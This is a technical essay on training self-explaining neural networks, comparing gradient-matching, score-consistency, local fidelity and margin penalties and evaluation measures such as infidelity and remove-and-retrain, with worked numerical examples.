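The prediction is correct because the weighted sum plus the intercept is xᵀ∇f(x) + f(x) − xᵀ∇f(x) = f(x), and the penalty is zero because the scores equal the gradient. Geometrically, the model outputs the tangent plane of f at each input. For x₁x₂ at (3, 4), the scores are 4 and 3 and the intercept is −12, so the prediction is 12 + 12 − 12 = 12. Hammer and colleagues use this tangent plane as the correct answer in their test with 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, for which the intercept is 1 − x₁x₂.

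Srinivas and Fleuret explain that the extra term is needed because a linear model of D features has D + 1 parameters, which D scores can't fully represent. They prove that, for piecewise linear functions in general, if the feature scores stay fixed within each linear piece, the scores and the input together don't contain enough information to recover the output. For a ReLU network with biases, they show that the output is ∇f(x)ᵀx plus a term that comes from the biases and varies with the input.

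The tangent plane describes small changes well, but it can mislead people who read a contribution as the effect of removing a feature. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the faithful score is 0 and the whole output of 1 comes from the intercept, but setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

Now consider the function f(x) = sin(10x) with one feature. Its slope is 10cos(10x), so the tangent-line model has

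θ(x) = 10cos(10x) and θ₀(x) = sin(10x) − 10x cos(10x)

| x | Slope | Relevance score | Contribution | Intercept | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.157 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.314 | −10 | −10 | −3.14 | 3.14 | 0 |

The score matches the slope in every row and at every point between rows, so the penalty is exactly zero. But the score goes from 10 at x = 0 to −10 at x = 0.314, while the prediction is 0 at both points. The score's local Lipschitz constant peaks at 100.

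The previous section rewrote the penalty as the part of the gradient that comes from changing scores, which shows how this can happen. The changing score contributes xθ′(x) = −100x sin(10x) to the slope of the output, and the intercept contributes θ₀′(x) = 100x sin(10x). These cancel, so the penalty is zero even though the score is changing.

When the scores equal the gradient, they change as the gradient does, and how much it changes depends on the curvature of f. If the size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, stays below some number, the gradient changes by at most that number times the distance moved. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives a limit of this kind for gradient explanations. The 100 in the sin(10x) example comes from the second derivative, −100sin(10x). *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed that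 a neural network's explanations can be changed drastically while its output stays constant, and attributed this to high curvature. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is infinite, as in the max(x₁, x₂) example. A penalty that only matches scores to slopes doesn't reduce any of this curvature, because setting the scores equal to the gradient gives zero penalty for any smooth function, however curved.

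A function can have this problem without looking wavy. The function x + 0.01sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, so the two look identical on a graph of ordinary size, but its slope, 1 + 10cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) analyse functions with such tiny wiggles. They call an explanation informative if knowing it, in addition to the prediction, reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be computing. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. For nearly linear functions with wiggles, and for differentiable functions in general, the exact gradient at a point is not informative. They prove this by changing a function only in a tiny neighbourhood of the point, so that it has the required gradient there.

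Günther and colleagues' result about post-hoc explanations also applies to self-explaining models. If such a model has a penalty of zero, its scores are the gradient, and we learn no more about the function from them than from a gradient computed afterwards.

### From stable scores to faithful ones

The implication also runs the other way, within limits. Without an intercept, the mismatch is the length of the part that comes from changing scores, Σ xᵢ∇θᵢ(x). If the scores have the Lipschitz constant L, this part can't be longer than L times the length of x, so

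‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖

Stable scores are therefore approximately faithful if the input isn't too far from the origin. The earlier one-parameter model with the score 3x reaches this limit, since L is 3 and the gap at x = 2 was 6. The equal split of x₁x₂ reaches it too. Its scores (x₂/2, x₁/2) have L = 1/2, and the gap is 2.5 at (3, 4), which is 5 from the origin.

The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the features' units. With blood pressure recorded as 120 and age as 60, ‖x‖ is about 134, and even L = 0.1 allows a mismatch of 13. With 20 features rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ‖x‖ is typically around 4.5, and the same L allows a mismatch of only about 0.45. The guarantee is then strongest for average cases and weakest for unusual ones, which are often the ones that need explaining.

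Together with the lower bound on the mismatch, this also limits how stable the scores can be:

L ≥ |xᵀ∇f(x) − f(x)| / ‖x‖²

For x₁x₂, the right side reaches its maximum of 1/2 where the two features are equal. So without an intercept, no scores for this function can have an L below 1/2, and the equal split is as stable as possible.

A free intercept removes the guarantee completely. Any fixed list of numbers c can serve as the scores for every input if the intercept is set to f(x) − cᵀx. The predictions are then correct and the scores never change. With c = 0 the intercept makes the whole prediction, as nearly happened in the network that Hammer and colleagues trained. But c could also be (5, −2) for x₁x₂, and then the scores would indicate, for every input, a strong positive effect of the first feature and a negative effect of the second. Perfectly stable scores can therefore be trivial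 in the sense used by Günther and colleagues, who apply the term to explanations that don't depend on the function at all and so don't rule out any function.

### One penalty for two properties

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write in their abstract that regularisation enforces both faithfulness and stability, and they describe λ as trading performance against the stability of the scores. Later authors interpret the penalty in different ways. Ji and colleagues describe it as a constraint that makes the scores equal the model's sensitivity to its inputs, which is faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats the same difference between the gradient and the scores as a measure of instability.

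Without an intercept, the second reading is partly right, because a large mismatch at a moderate distance from the origin requires a large L. With a free intercept, the size of the mismatch no longer indicates whether the scores are stable. For sin(10x), the tangent-line scores have no mismatch but are very unstable, while scores of zero are perfectly stable despite a mismatch of 10 at x = 0.

The confusion probably comes from the penalty's derivation, which starts from constant scores. Constant scores with a constant intercept imply a zero penalty, but a zero penalty implies constant scores only under the extra conditions above.

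Earlier in the same paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola state a stronger requirement, which would have given them both properties. They ask that

∇f(x) ≈ θ(x₀) for all x in a neighbourhood of x₀

Here the scores at each input x₀ have to match the gradient at every point x in a neighbourhood of x₀. If they do so to within ε for every x₀, then they are faithful to within ε, because x can be x₀ itself. They are also stable. When the neighbourhoods of two inputs overlap, both sets of scores are within ε of the gradient at a shared point, so they differ from each other by at most 2ε. The function sin(10x) can't meet this condition with a small ε if a neighbourhood includes the interval from 0 to 0.314. Its gradient falls from 10 to −10 there, so any single score is wrong by at least 10 somewhere. However, the penalty added to the loss doesn't include a neighbourhood.

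We can see what this costs by using the scores at x₀ to predict the output after a step d. Let m be the mismatch between scores and slopes at x₀, and let K be the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along the step. The error of the prediction then satisfies

|f(x₀ + d) − f(x₀) − θ(x₀)ᵀd| ≤ m‖d‖ + ½K‖d‖²

The gradient-matching penalty reduces m. If m is zero everywhere, K is also the fastest rate at which the scores change, so limiting the instability of the scores limits the second term. For sin(10x), starting from x = 0, m is 0 and K is 100. A step of 0.01 gives an error of at most 0.005, so the score predicts the change in output well at that distance. For a step of 0.314, the score of 10 predicts a rise of 3.14, but the output doesn't rise. The limit on the error for that step is 4.9, which is too large to be useful because the output always stays between −1 and 1.

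Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They show that gradients become informative when the function's slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate, and that bounded slopes alone are not enough. For functions known only to have bounded slopes, it is enough to supply the gradient together with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. The definition of a locally difference-bounded model requires that such a radius and limit exist, but not that anyone know their values.

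## How can stability across a neighbourhood be trained directly?

We could directly penalise violations of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stronger requirement, that the scores at x₀ match the gradient at every nearby point. For every training example, we would then have to compute the gradient at several neighbours and backpropagate through each gradient, so the computation needed for double backpropagation would grow with the number of neighbours. Other penalties need less computation but don't all rule out the same failures. They compare the scores of neighbouring inputs, use the scores at one input to predict the output at another, or push the kinks of a ReLU network away from the data.

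### Comparing the scores of neighbours

A score-consistency penalty is the squared distance between the scores of an input x and those of a nearby input x′:

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖²

A self-explaining model outputs its scores anyway, so this takes one extra forward pass and no double backpropagation. The main decision is how to pick x′.

The easiest way is to add random noise to x. If the noise has a small variance σ² in every feature, the average penalty is about

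σ² Σ (∂θᵢ/∂xⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all scores and all features. Random noise can largely miss a direction in which the scores change fast, though. Suppose a model has 100 features and one of its scores has a slope of 10 in a single direction and is flat in all others. A random step of length 0.1 typically has only a tenth of its length in that direction, so the score changes by about 0.1. The worst step of the same length changes it by 1. To penalise the worst case, training has to search for it at every step, which takes extra passes through the network.

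*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) applies a worst-case penalty to integrated gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up the gradient along a path between two inputs to divide the change in the output among the features. The penalty limits the size of these attributions for the change in the training loss between x and x′. If we measure size by adding up the attributions, training with the penalty becomes ordinary adversarial training, in which a network learns from the most harmful small changes to its inputs. Attributions of 5 and −5 then cancel, and the penalty is zero although both features had a large effect.

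In a single-layer network, this cancellation doesn't happen in the worst case. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that, for single-layer networks and a class of loss functions, penalising the worst-case change in integrated gradients is the same as adversarial training. Such a network's output depends on one weighted sum of the features. An attacker does the most harm by moving every feature in the direction that pushes the sum the wrong way, so all the attributions have the same sign. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and for them penalising the output is a poor substitute for penalising the scores.

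A small score-consistency penalty is direct evidence that the scores are stable, at least near the training examples. If the intercept is free, it is not evidence that they are faithful, because the model can then get a penalty of zero with any constant scores, even wrong ones.

Adding the gradient-matching penalty would close this loophole. The scores would then have to equal the slopes and also change slowly, so the slopes would have to change slowly too. Together, the two penalties limit the curvature of the function, which neither does alone when the intercept is free.

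### Time steps as neighbours

In a time series, the neighbour can be the next time step. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, built a model of this kind to find out which variables in a system influence which others. One variable Granger-causes another if the second variable's future values depend on the first one's past values. Their model, generalised vector autoregression (GVAR), predicts all variables at time t from their values at the K previous steps:

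x_t = Σ Ψₖ(x_{t−k}) x_{t−k} + noise

The sum runs over k from 1 to K. Each Ψₖ is a table of relevance scores that a separate neural network outputs, with one score for the effect of every variable on every other. With 20 variables and five past steps, as in one of their experiments, the model has 2,000 scores at each time step. The training loss is an average over time of

‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λR(Ψ_t) + γ‖Ψ_{t+1} − Ψ_t‖²

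where x̂_t is the prediction and Ψ_t collects all the scores at time t. The term R pushes scores towards zero, and the last term, weighted by γ, makes them change slowly over time. Marcinkevičs and Vogt use this last term instead of SENN's gradient-matching penalty. If it is exactly zero, the scores are the same at every step, and on the training data the model is an ordinary linear autoregression.

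They tried different penalty weights on simulated data with known influences. On the Lorenz 96 system, a standard test case for such methods, moderate smoothing helped somewhat to recover the influences, but sparsity mattered more. On simulated brain scans with only 200 time points, both penalties helped considerably. On a simulation of predators and prey, the scores nearly always had the right sign, with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 for positive influences and 0.999 for negative ones (chance is 0.5). A linear autoregression reached 0.85 and 0.78, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing because the two models differ in many other ways.

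Closeness in time is also only a rough substitute for similarity. If a system changes fast, two consecutive states can be far apart, and the penalty still pushes their scores together. It never compares two nearly identical states that occur a thousand steps apart. Dividing each change in the scores by the distance between the two states would bring the penalty closer to the definition of stability.

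### Predicting nearby outputs from the scores

Hammer and colleagues add local fidelity regularisation to IMN. It penalises the errors that people would make if they used the scores at one input to predict the output at another.

1. Pick a random neighbour x′ from the training data that has the same class or, in regression, a similar target value.
2. Draw a random number t between 0 and 1 and create the synthetic point x̃ = x + t(x′ − x), which lies on the line between the two examples. This kind of interpolation comes from SMOTE, a method for enlarging small classes in a dataset.
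3. Run the model on x̃ to get its actual output f(x̃).
4. Predict that output with the scores and intercept of the original example, θ₀(x) + θ(x)ᵀx̃.
5. Square the difference, and average over K synthetic points.

The penalty is therefore

(1/K) Σ (f(x̃ₖ) − θ₀(x) − θ(x)ᵀx̃ₖ)²

and the full loss is the prediction error, plus IMN's sparsity penalty, plus this term with a weight γ. Training needs K extra forward passes per example and an ordinary backward pass. The interpolation is there because rows of a table with many columns tend to be far apart, so the nearest real neighbour may be too distant for a linear prediction to make sense.

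We can try this on the earlier function x₁ + 3x₂ with the misleading scores (7, 0) at (2, 4). At the neighbour (2, 5) the output is 17 and the scores predict 14, so the squared error is 9. At (3, 4) the output is 15 and the scores predict 21, so the squared error is 36. But at (3, 6) the output and the prediction are both 21. The errors in the two scores cancel along the line from (2, 4) to (3, 6), so one neighbour isn't enough. To determine all the scores at a point, we need neighbours in as many independent directions as there are features, and one of the datasets that Hammer and colleagues used has 1,636 features. Interpolation doesn't help, because synthetic points lie on the lines between real ones and add no new directions.

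Unlike a score-consistency penalty, this one penalises constant scores with a free intercept. The prediction for the synthetic point uses the intercept for x, so the intercept can't adjust to that point.

### The penalty on curvature

A Taylor expansion shows what the penalty measures. Write v for the step x′ − x from the example to its neighbour, and H for the Hessian at x. The output at the synthetic point is approximately

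f(x) + t∇f(x)ᵀv + ½t²vᵀHv

The scores and intercept at x reproduce f(x) exactly, so their prediction is f(x) + tθ(x)ᵀv. Subtracting the two gives

error ≈ ta + t²b, with a = (∇f(x) − θ(x))ᵀv and b = ½vᵀHv

Here a is the mismatch between slopes and scores in the direction of the neighbour, and b is the curvature of the function in that direction. The average squared error over all t between 0 and 1 is

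a²/3 + ab/2 + b²/5

This is zero only if a and b are both zero. The penalty therefore punishes mismatch, as gradient matching does, and also curvature, but only along lines between data points.

Because of the middle term, a mismatch can offset most of the curvature when all the neighbours lie on one side. For the function x² at x = 0 with a single neighbour at x = 1, a score equal to the true slope of 0 gives a penalty of 0.2, but a score of 0.75 gives only 0.0125. If we add a second neighbour at x = −1, the two neighbours' middle terms cancel and the best score is 0, which matches the true slope. So we should expect scores to be closest to the slopes in the middle of the data and to deviate more at its edges.

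For a function as wavy as sin(10x), the penalty depends on how far away the neighbours are. The next table shows the penalty at x = 0, where the slope is 10.

| Distance to the neighbour | Penalty if the score is 10 | Score with the lowest penalty | Lowest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | nearly 0 | 9.99 | nearly 0 |
| 0.157 | 0.05 | 7.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.314 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.628 | 15.7 | −0.76 | 0.42 |

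When the neighbour is very close, the penalty amounts to gradient matching and allows the unstable scores described in the previous section. With the neighbour at 0.314, the score of 10 predicts badly and the penalty is large. In the last row, the best score is slightly negative, although the function rises most steeply at x = 0. That score describes the trend between data points and is useless for predicting the effect of a small change.

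The function is fixed in the table, but training can also lower the penalty by making the function closer to linear. In the last two rows, that is the only way to bring the penalty close to zero. The synthetic points have no labels, so labels don't prevent this.

The earlier function x + 0.01sin(1000x) supports Hammer and colleagues' objection that exact gradients pick up noise. Its slope at x = 0 is 11, so gradient matching would train the score towards 11. Averaged uniformly over neighbours within 0.1 of that point, the penalty is about 0.33 for a score of 11 and 0.00005 for a score of 1, which ignores the wiggle.

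Stability follows only in part. Suppose the scores at x predict the output at x′ with an error of at most e, and the scores at x′ predict the output at x equally well. Adding the two errors gives

|(θ(x) − θ(x′))ᵀ(x′ − x)| ≤ 2e

So the two examples' scores must give nearly the same estimate of the effect of moving from one example to the other, though their estimates for moves in other directions can still differ.

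This gap matters most when features are strongly correlated. For example, if x₁ always equals x₂ in a table, a model that computes x₁ + 3x₂ could have the scores (4, 0) and the intercept 3x₂ − 3x₁. On every row and every line between rows, the intercept is zero and the scores predict the output perfectly, so the local fidelity penalty is zero. The squared gradient-matching penalty, however, is 18. The scores are correct for describing differences between rows but wrong for predicting what happens when someone raises x₁ alone by one unit, because the output then rises by 1, not 4.

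Restricting neighbours to the same class probably has a similar effect in classification. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what would lead to approval, but the penalty tests the scores mostly on other refused applicants.

To choose the weight γ, Hammer and colleagues maximise the average of a performance measure between 0 and 1 and the ratio

I₀ / (I_γ + I₀)

where I_γ is the penalty on validation data for a model trained with weight γ, and I₀ is the same for a model trained without it. The ratio is 0.5 if the penalty made no difference and 1 if the scores predict perfectly. The selected models typically had ratios between 0.98 and 0.99. In that range, halving the remaining error adds only about as much to the total as one percentage point of performance, so the procedure has little reason to go further. Someone who cares more about faithful scores can change the weights in the average.

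### Local fidelity without built-in scores

The idea of training for local fidelity is older than IMN. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, wanted ordinary networks to be easier to explain with post-hoc methods such as LIME. These networks output no scores, so there is nothing to extrapolate from. Their method, ExpO, fits a new linear model around every training example:

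1. Sample m points around x from a normal distribution.
2. Compute the network's predictions at these points.
3. Fit a linear model to the predictions by least squares.
4. Use the mean squared error of the fit as the penalty, and backpropagate through the fit as well as the network.

The penalty measures the part of the network's behaviour that no linear model can describe. For sin(10x) around x = 0, with points spread evenly up to 0.314 on both sides, it is 0.20, the lowest penalty in the corresponding row of the table above. Applied to a self-explaining model, ExpO would make the function more linear but wouldn't constrain the model's own scores, since they don't appear in the penalty. Hammer and colleagues' penalty also includes the difference between those scores and the best linear fit.

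The method uses sampling rather than a Taylor approximation because a Taylor approximation can't be adjusted to the size of the neighbourhood, and because approximations at two close points can be radically different. It rescales all features to a standard deviation of 1, then samples with a standard deviation of 0.5. Unlike interpolation between data points, this sampling covers every direction, but it changes each feature independently and so produces combinations that don't occur in real data.

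Covering every direction is slow because the number of points m must be at least the number of features d, and the time to fit the linear model then grows as d³. With fewer points, the model fits perfectly and the penalty is zero. A faster version perturbs one randomly chosen feature at a time and fits a line along it. On a dataset with 90 features, this doubled the speed of each training step. However, it only checks for curvature along single features, so it misses interactions such as x₁x₂, which is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed.

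Plumb and colleagues report that on their tabular regression datasets, the full version reduced the error of LIME's explanations by at least about 20%, and often by more than half. They also asked people to raise a model's predicted house price by a set amount, changing one feature at a time with the help of explanations. The 54 participants whose data they kept needed 8.0 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.5 with the normal one. Some who preferred the normal model said it made the target easier to hit, probably because its predictions sometimes jumped into the right range by accident.

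Their comparison with SENN, on a breast cancer dataset, is more relevant to built-in scores. They measured how well explanations predict the output at nearby points and how much explanations change between nearby points.

| | Squared prediction error nearby | Squared change in explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SENN, using its own scores | 0.000031 | 0.0021 |
| Strongly penalised ExpO model, explained by LIME | 0.0035 | 0.000024 |

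Plumb and colleagues call these numbers generally comparable, but SENN's error is about 110 times lower and its instability about 90 times higher. We would expect this if the gradient-matching penalty makes the scores match the slopes without keeping the scores stable. However, the comparison uses only one small dataset, and part of the difference must come from LIME.

ExpO-Stability is a different penalty, used for images because a linear model over pixels means little. It measures the mean squared change in the model's output between x and nearby points. Because it doesn't compare explanations, it penalizes a steep linear function even though that function's explanation never changes. On handwritten digits, it reduced the instability of gradient explanations from 6.94 to 0.0008. That measure scales with the square of the gradients' size, so gradients 93 times smaller would produce the same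 drop without any change in how they vary relative to their size.

### Moving the kinks away from the data

Sampling can check stability only at the sampled points. For ReLU networks, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute a radius around each input within which the gradient provably doesn't change, and then train the network to make that radius larger.

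A ReLU unit switches on or off when its input z crosses zero, and the network is linear as long as no unit switches. Around a given input x, each z is then also a linear function of the input, so the inputs at which the unit would switch form a flat surface (a line if there are two features). The distance from x to this surface is

|z| / ‖∇z‖

where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the input. If z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, for example, then z is 15 at the input (3, 4), the gradient has length 5, and the unit switches at a distance of 3. The smallest such distance over all units is the margin. A network that computes the larger of two features has to switch where they are equal, so its margin at (5, 4.99) can't exceed 0.007.

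The direct way to enlarge the margins is to subtract them from the loss:

prediction error − λ min |z| / ‖∇z‖

This is hard to optimise because it depends on only one unit at a time and because the fraction can grow without limit. Lee and colleagues replace it with a smoother loss, which borrows from support vector machines:

prediction error + λ max [‖∇z‖² + C max(0, 1 − |z|)]

The outer maximum is over all units. The first part of the bracket makes ∇z small, and the second part is zero once |z| is at least 1. If |z| ≥ 1, the unit's distance is at least 1/‖∇z‖, so a smaller gradient raises this lower bound. The final version, called ROLL, averages the bracket over the units where it is largest instead of taking only the maximum. Averaging over all units worked well, so the models selected for handwritten digits used that average.

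The loss uses the gradient of every unit, and a separate backward pass for each would take far too long. Lee and colleagues use the fact that the network is linear as long as every unit keeps its current state. They freeze these states, then feed in an all-zero input and, for each feature, an input with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the all-zero input's results from each of the others gives the exact gradients of all units with respect to each feature. For large inputs, they do this for a random sample of features, which gives the right sum of squared gradients on average.

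| Training step on handwritten digits | Time in milliseconds |
| --- | --- |
| Normal training | 1.29 |
| ROLL with backpropagation | 311.85 |
| ROLL with frozen states | 26.67 |
| ROLL with frozen states, three sampled features | 2.98 |

The sampled version takes about 2.3 times as long as normal training, and Lee and colleagues found its results comparable to the full version.

The median margin on test digits was 0.0006 with normal training, 0.0092 with ROLL at the same accuracy, and 0.0297 with a stronger setting at slightly lower accuracy. These are large relative gains, but the margins are still tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest margin covers a change of about 8 out of 255 grey levels in a single pixel, and less per pixel if several change. At the strongest setting, the 10,000 test digits fell into 8,523 linear regions, and some regions contained both ones and sevens,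 so the model had identical gradients for those digits.

The effect was much weaker on larger photographs. Computing margins for them took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed near each image. ROLL reduced the median change by about 6%, both for random nearby images and for those with the largest change they could find.

The margin guarantees a stable gradient around an input, and we can compute it for any new input after training. But it ends at the first kink, even a harmless one, and doesn't limit how much the gradient changes beyond that point. It also doesn't protect against adversarial examples. Lee and colleagues point out that a stable gradient can be large, in which case a small change to the input can still flip the prediction.

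Applying the method to a self-explaining model takes some care, because f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx isn't piecewise linear even if a ReLU network outputs the scores. It multiplies piecewise linear scores by the features, so it is quadratic between kinks. Within the margin of the score network, the scores change at a constant rate. We could compute that rate exactly to get a true Lipschitz constant for the scores within a known radius. The formal definition of SENN leaves both the constant and the radius unspecified.

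Keeping ReLU units away from their switching points has since also become useful for networks inside optimisation problems, where every unit that might switch adds a yes-or-no variable for the solver. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) penalises each unit by how far it is from being always on or always off, given a lower and an upper bound on z. If this penalty were zero for every unit, the network would be linear over the entire range of inputs that the bounds cover, whereas Lee and colleagues ask for linearity only around each data point.

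### Curvature and the learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that training with a large learning rate may produce smoother gradients without any penalty. Training with large steps tends to settle where the loss changes slowly as the network's parameters change. They prove that a larger learning rate also leads to lower expected curvature with respect to the input, late in training and under certain assumptions about the network.

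They tested this on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, using a small set of photographs. They measured the largest change they could find in the direction of the gradient explanation near an image, on a scale from 0 to 2. This change averaged 0.61 with standard training, 0.11 with a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient, and 0.10 with a large learning rate. The penalty made training about four times slower, while the large learning rate added almost no training time.

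These are ordinary classifiers, and a self-explaining model would benefit only if its scores followed its gradient. Another result from Mehrpanah and colleagues suggests that they may not. Transformers use attention weights to determine how much each part of the input counts in a layer's calculation, and some people read these weights as relevance scores. In standard transformers, the large learning rate made the gradients steadier but often didn't help the attention weights, and could make them less stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the weights must add up to 1. Under this rule, larger learning rates concentrate attention on fewer parts of the input, and concentrated attention can shift further when the input changes.

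## How are faithfulness and stability measured, and what do the measures miss?

A network can lower the penalty during training in several ways that leave its scores misleading, so researchers evaluate the finished model's scores separately. The evaluation measures also miss some errors, and we can find out which by applying the measures to scores we know are wrong.

### Removing a feature

If a feature with a high score matters, removing it should change the prediction a lot. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove an input's features one at a time, record how far the probability of the predicted class drops each time, and correlate these drops with the relevance scores.

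For most models, it is unclear what removing a feature means, because a black square pasted over part of a photograph is still input to the model. In a SENN, setting a feature's score to zero deletes its term from the sum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that this makes the removal test more reliable.

It also makes the test nearly uninformative. With the other scores held fixed, deleting a feature's term lowers the sum by exactly that feature's contribution, however the model would respond if the feature itself changed. For example, the false scores (7, 0) at the input (2, 4) give contributions of 14 and 0, and deleting the terms one at a time lowers the sum by 14 and 0. A network that predicts with its intercept does equally well, because its scores and the drops are all close to zero. Sarpong and Commey note a similar problem with checking whether contributions add up to the change in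 the output, because methods designed to make them add up pass trivially.

Correct scores can fail the test. The drop in the sum is the score times the feature's value, but the test correlates it with the score alone. For example, the correct scores for a model that computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ are 1, 2 and 3. At the input (3, 1, −1), the drops are 3, 2 and −3, and their correlation with the scores is −0.93. Negative values are common in the SENN experiments because the benchmark tables are rescaled. Using contributions (score times value) instead of scores would fix this, but their correlation with the drops in the sum would always be 1.

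We can avoid the problem by changing the feature itself and letting the network recompute its scores. If the second feature goes from 4 to 0, the output of the (7, 0) model falls from 14 to 2, although the feature's score of 0 implies no change. But we then have to choose the replacement value. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) averages the output over the values that the feature could take, drawn either given the other features or independently of them. If x₁ always equals x₂, drawing x₁ given x₂ restores the old value, so neither feature seems to have any effect. Liu and colleagues describe the independent version as better for being "true to the model", which is what we want when judging a model's own scores.

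Correlations also ignore size, so the scores (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) get the same result. Published values can be hard to interpret too. Hammer and colleagues report a "faithfulness" of 0.58 for random scores on linear data, where the best method got 0.80, but a plain correlation would average about zero for random scores. A version of the measure that uses retraining exceeds 1, which no correlation can do, so these numbers must be on some other scale.

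### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, compare amounts instead of correlations. They subtract a random perturbation I from the input and define infidelity as the average of

(Iᵀθ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

The first term is the change in output that the scores predict, and the inner bracket is the actual change. In the running example, the scores (7, 0) have a squared error of (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.36 when the first feature falls by 0.1, and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 when the second does. For the scores (1, 3), both errors are zero.

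Which scores have the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of perturbation. Yeh and colleagues prove that for tiny perturbations of one feature at a time, these scores approach the gradient. But if the only perturbation is a jump from the input to a fixed baseline, any scores that add up to the right total are optimal. For example, with a baseline of (0, 0), the drop predicted from the scores (7, 0) is 14, which matches the actual drop in the output, so the infidelity is zero.

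Even accurate scores depend on the choice of perturbations. The function in the earlier example equals x up to x = 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2, the best score is 0 for small perturbations and 0.5 for setting x to zero. Each score is correct for its perturbation, so an infidelity value means little unless we know which perturbations were used.

Infidelity also depends on the size of the perturbations. Doubling the steps in the example from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the infidelity, though the scores are no worse. Hammer and colleagues therefore divide infidelity by the variance of the perturbations and call the result scaled infidelity. If the perturbations are independent across features, average zero and are small enough for the function to be nearly linear, scaled infidelity equals the squared distance between the scores and the gradient. For (7, 0) that is 45, the same as the squared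 gradient-matching penalty (or 22.5 if we average over the two features).

Scaled infidelity is also very close to the loss that local fidelity regularisation minimises. That penalty compares the output at a synthetic point x̃ with θ₀(x) + θ(x)ᵀx̃. Since θ₀(x) + θ(x)ᵀx is just f(x), the difference between the two equals

f(x̃) − f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ(x̃ − x)

and its square is the infidelity for the perturbation I = x − x̃. The penalty is therefore unscaled infidelity, with steps towards other data points as the perturbations. Hammer and colleagues themselves call it infidelity when they tune the penalty's weight.

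A low scaled infidelity on test data shows that the training carried over to new inputs. It is weaker evidence that the model's explanations are better than those of LIME or SHAP, because only the penalised model was trained to reduce nearly the same quantity. SHAP is at a further disadvantage if its values go into the formula unconverted, because they are contributions and the formula requires slopes. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing these two kinds of explanation separately.

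### Removing and retraining

When a prediction gets worse after features are removed, the reason may be that the altered input looks like nothing in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. The accuracy of an ordinary image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

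Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute the scores for every example in the training and test data.
2. Replace the highest-scoring features of each example, say the top 30%, with an uninformative value such as the average.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data. Hooker and colleagues do this five times and average.
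4. Repeat for other percentages, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen features.

Accuracy should fall faster with good scores than with random ones. ROAR uses only the order of the scores. It could show that (7, 0) is wrong, because removing the first feature leaves the more informative one. It can't distinguish (0, 3.5) from the true scores (1, 3), because both rank the features in the same order. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. They also note that models with explicit feature selection, such as through an L1 penalty, need special treatment. This probably applies to IMN too.

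More fundamentally, ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one whose scores we want to check. Hooker and colleagues validated it on data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, using a ranking that put the other 12 first. As these 12 were removed, performance fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until 75% of the features were gone. The researchers take this as proof that ROAR can detect a bad ranking. However, all 16 features share a noise term, and the original least-squares model uses the 12 uninformative features to cancel it, so faithful scores for that model would not be zero for those features. ROAR measures whether the remaining features contain the same information, not whether the original model used the removed ones.

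Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR results can also improve after changes that have nothing to do with the model. Blurring an image classifier's score map adds no information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Taking the maximum over small patches improved it in 74. The likely reason is that both operations turn scattered pixels into solid blocks, and removing blocks lowers accuracy more. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% when half of each image was removed as scattered random pixels and 28% when half was removed as one random rectangle. Table columns have no spatial layout, so this bias should matter less for tabular models.

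### Comparing scores with known effects

If we choose the function that generates the data, we know its true slopes. We can then train a model on the data and compare its scores with those slopes, as Hammer and colleagues did for 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. Their other synthetic tests use a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which also provides exact SHAP-style values for comparison.

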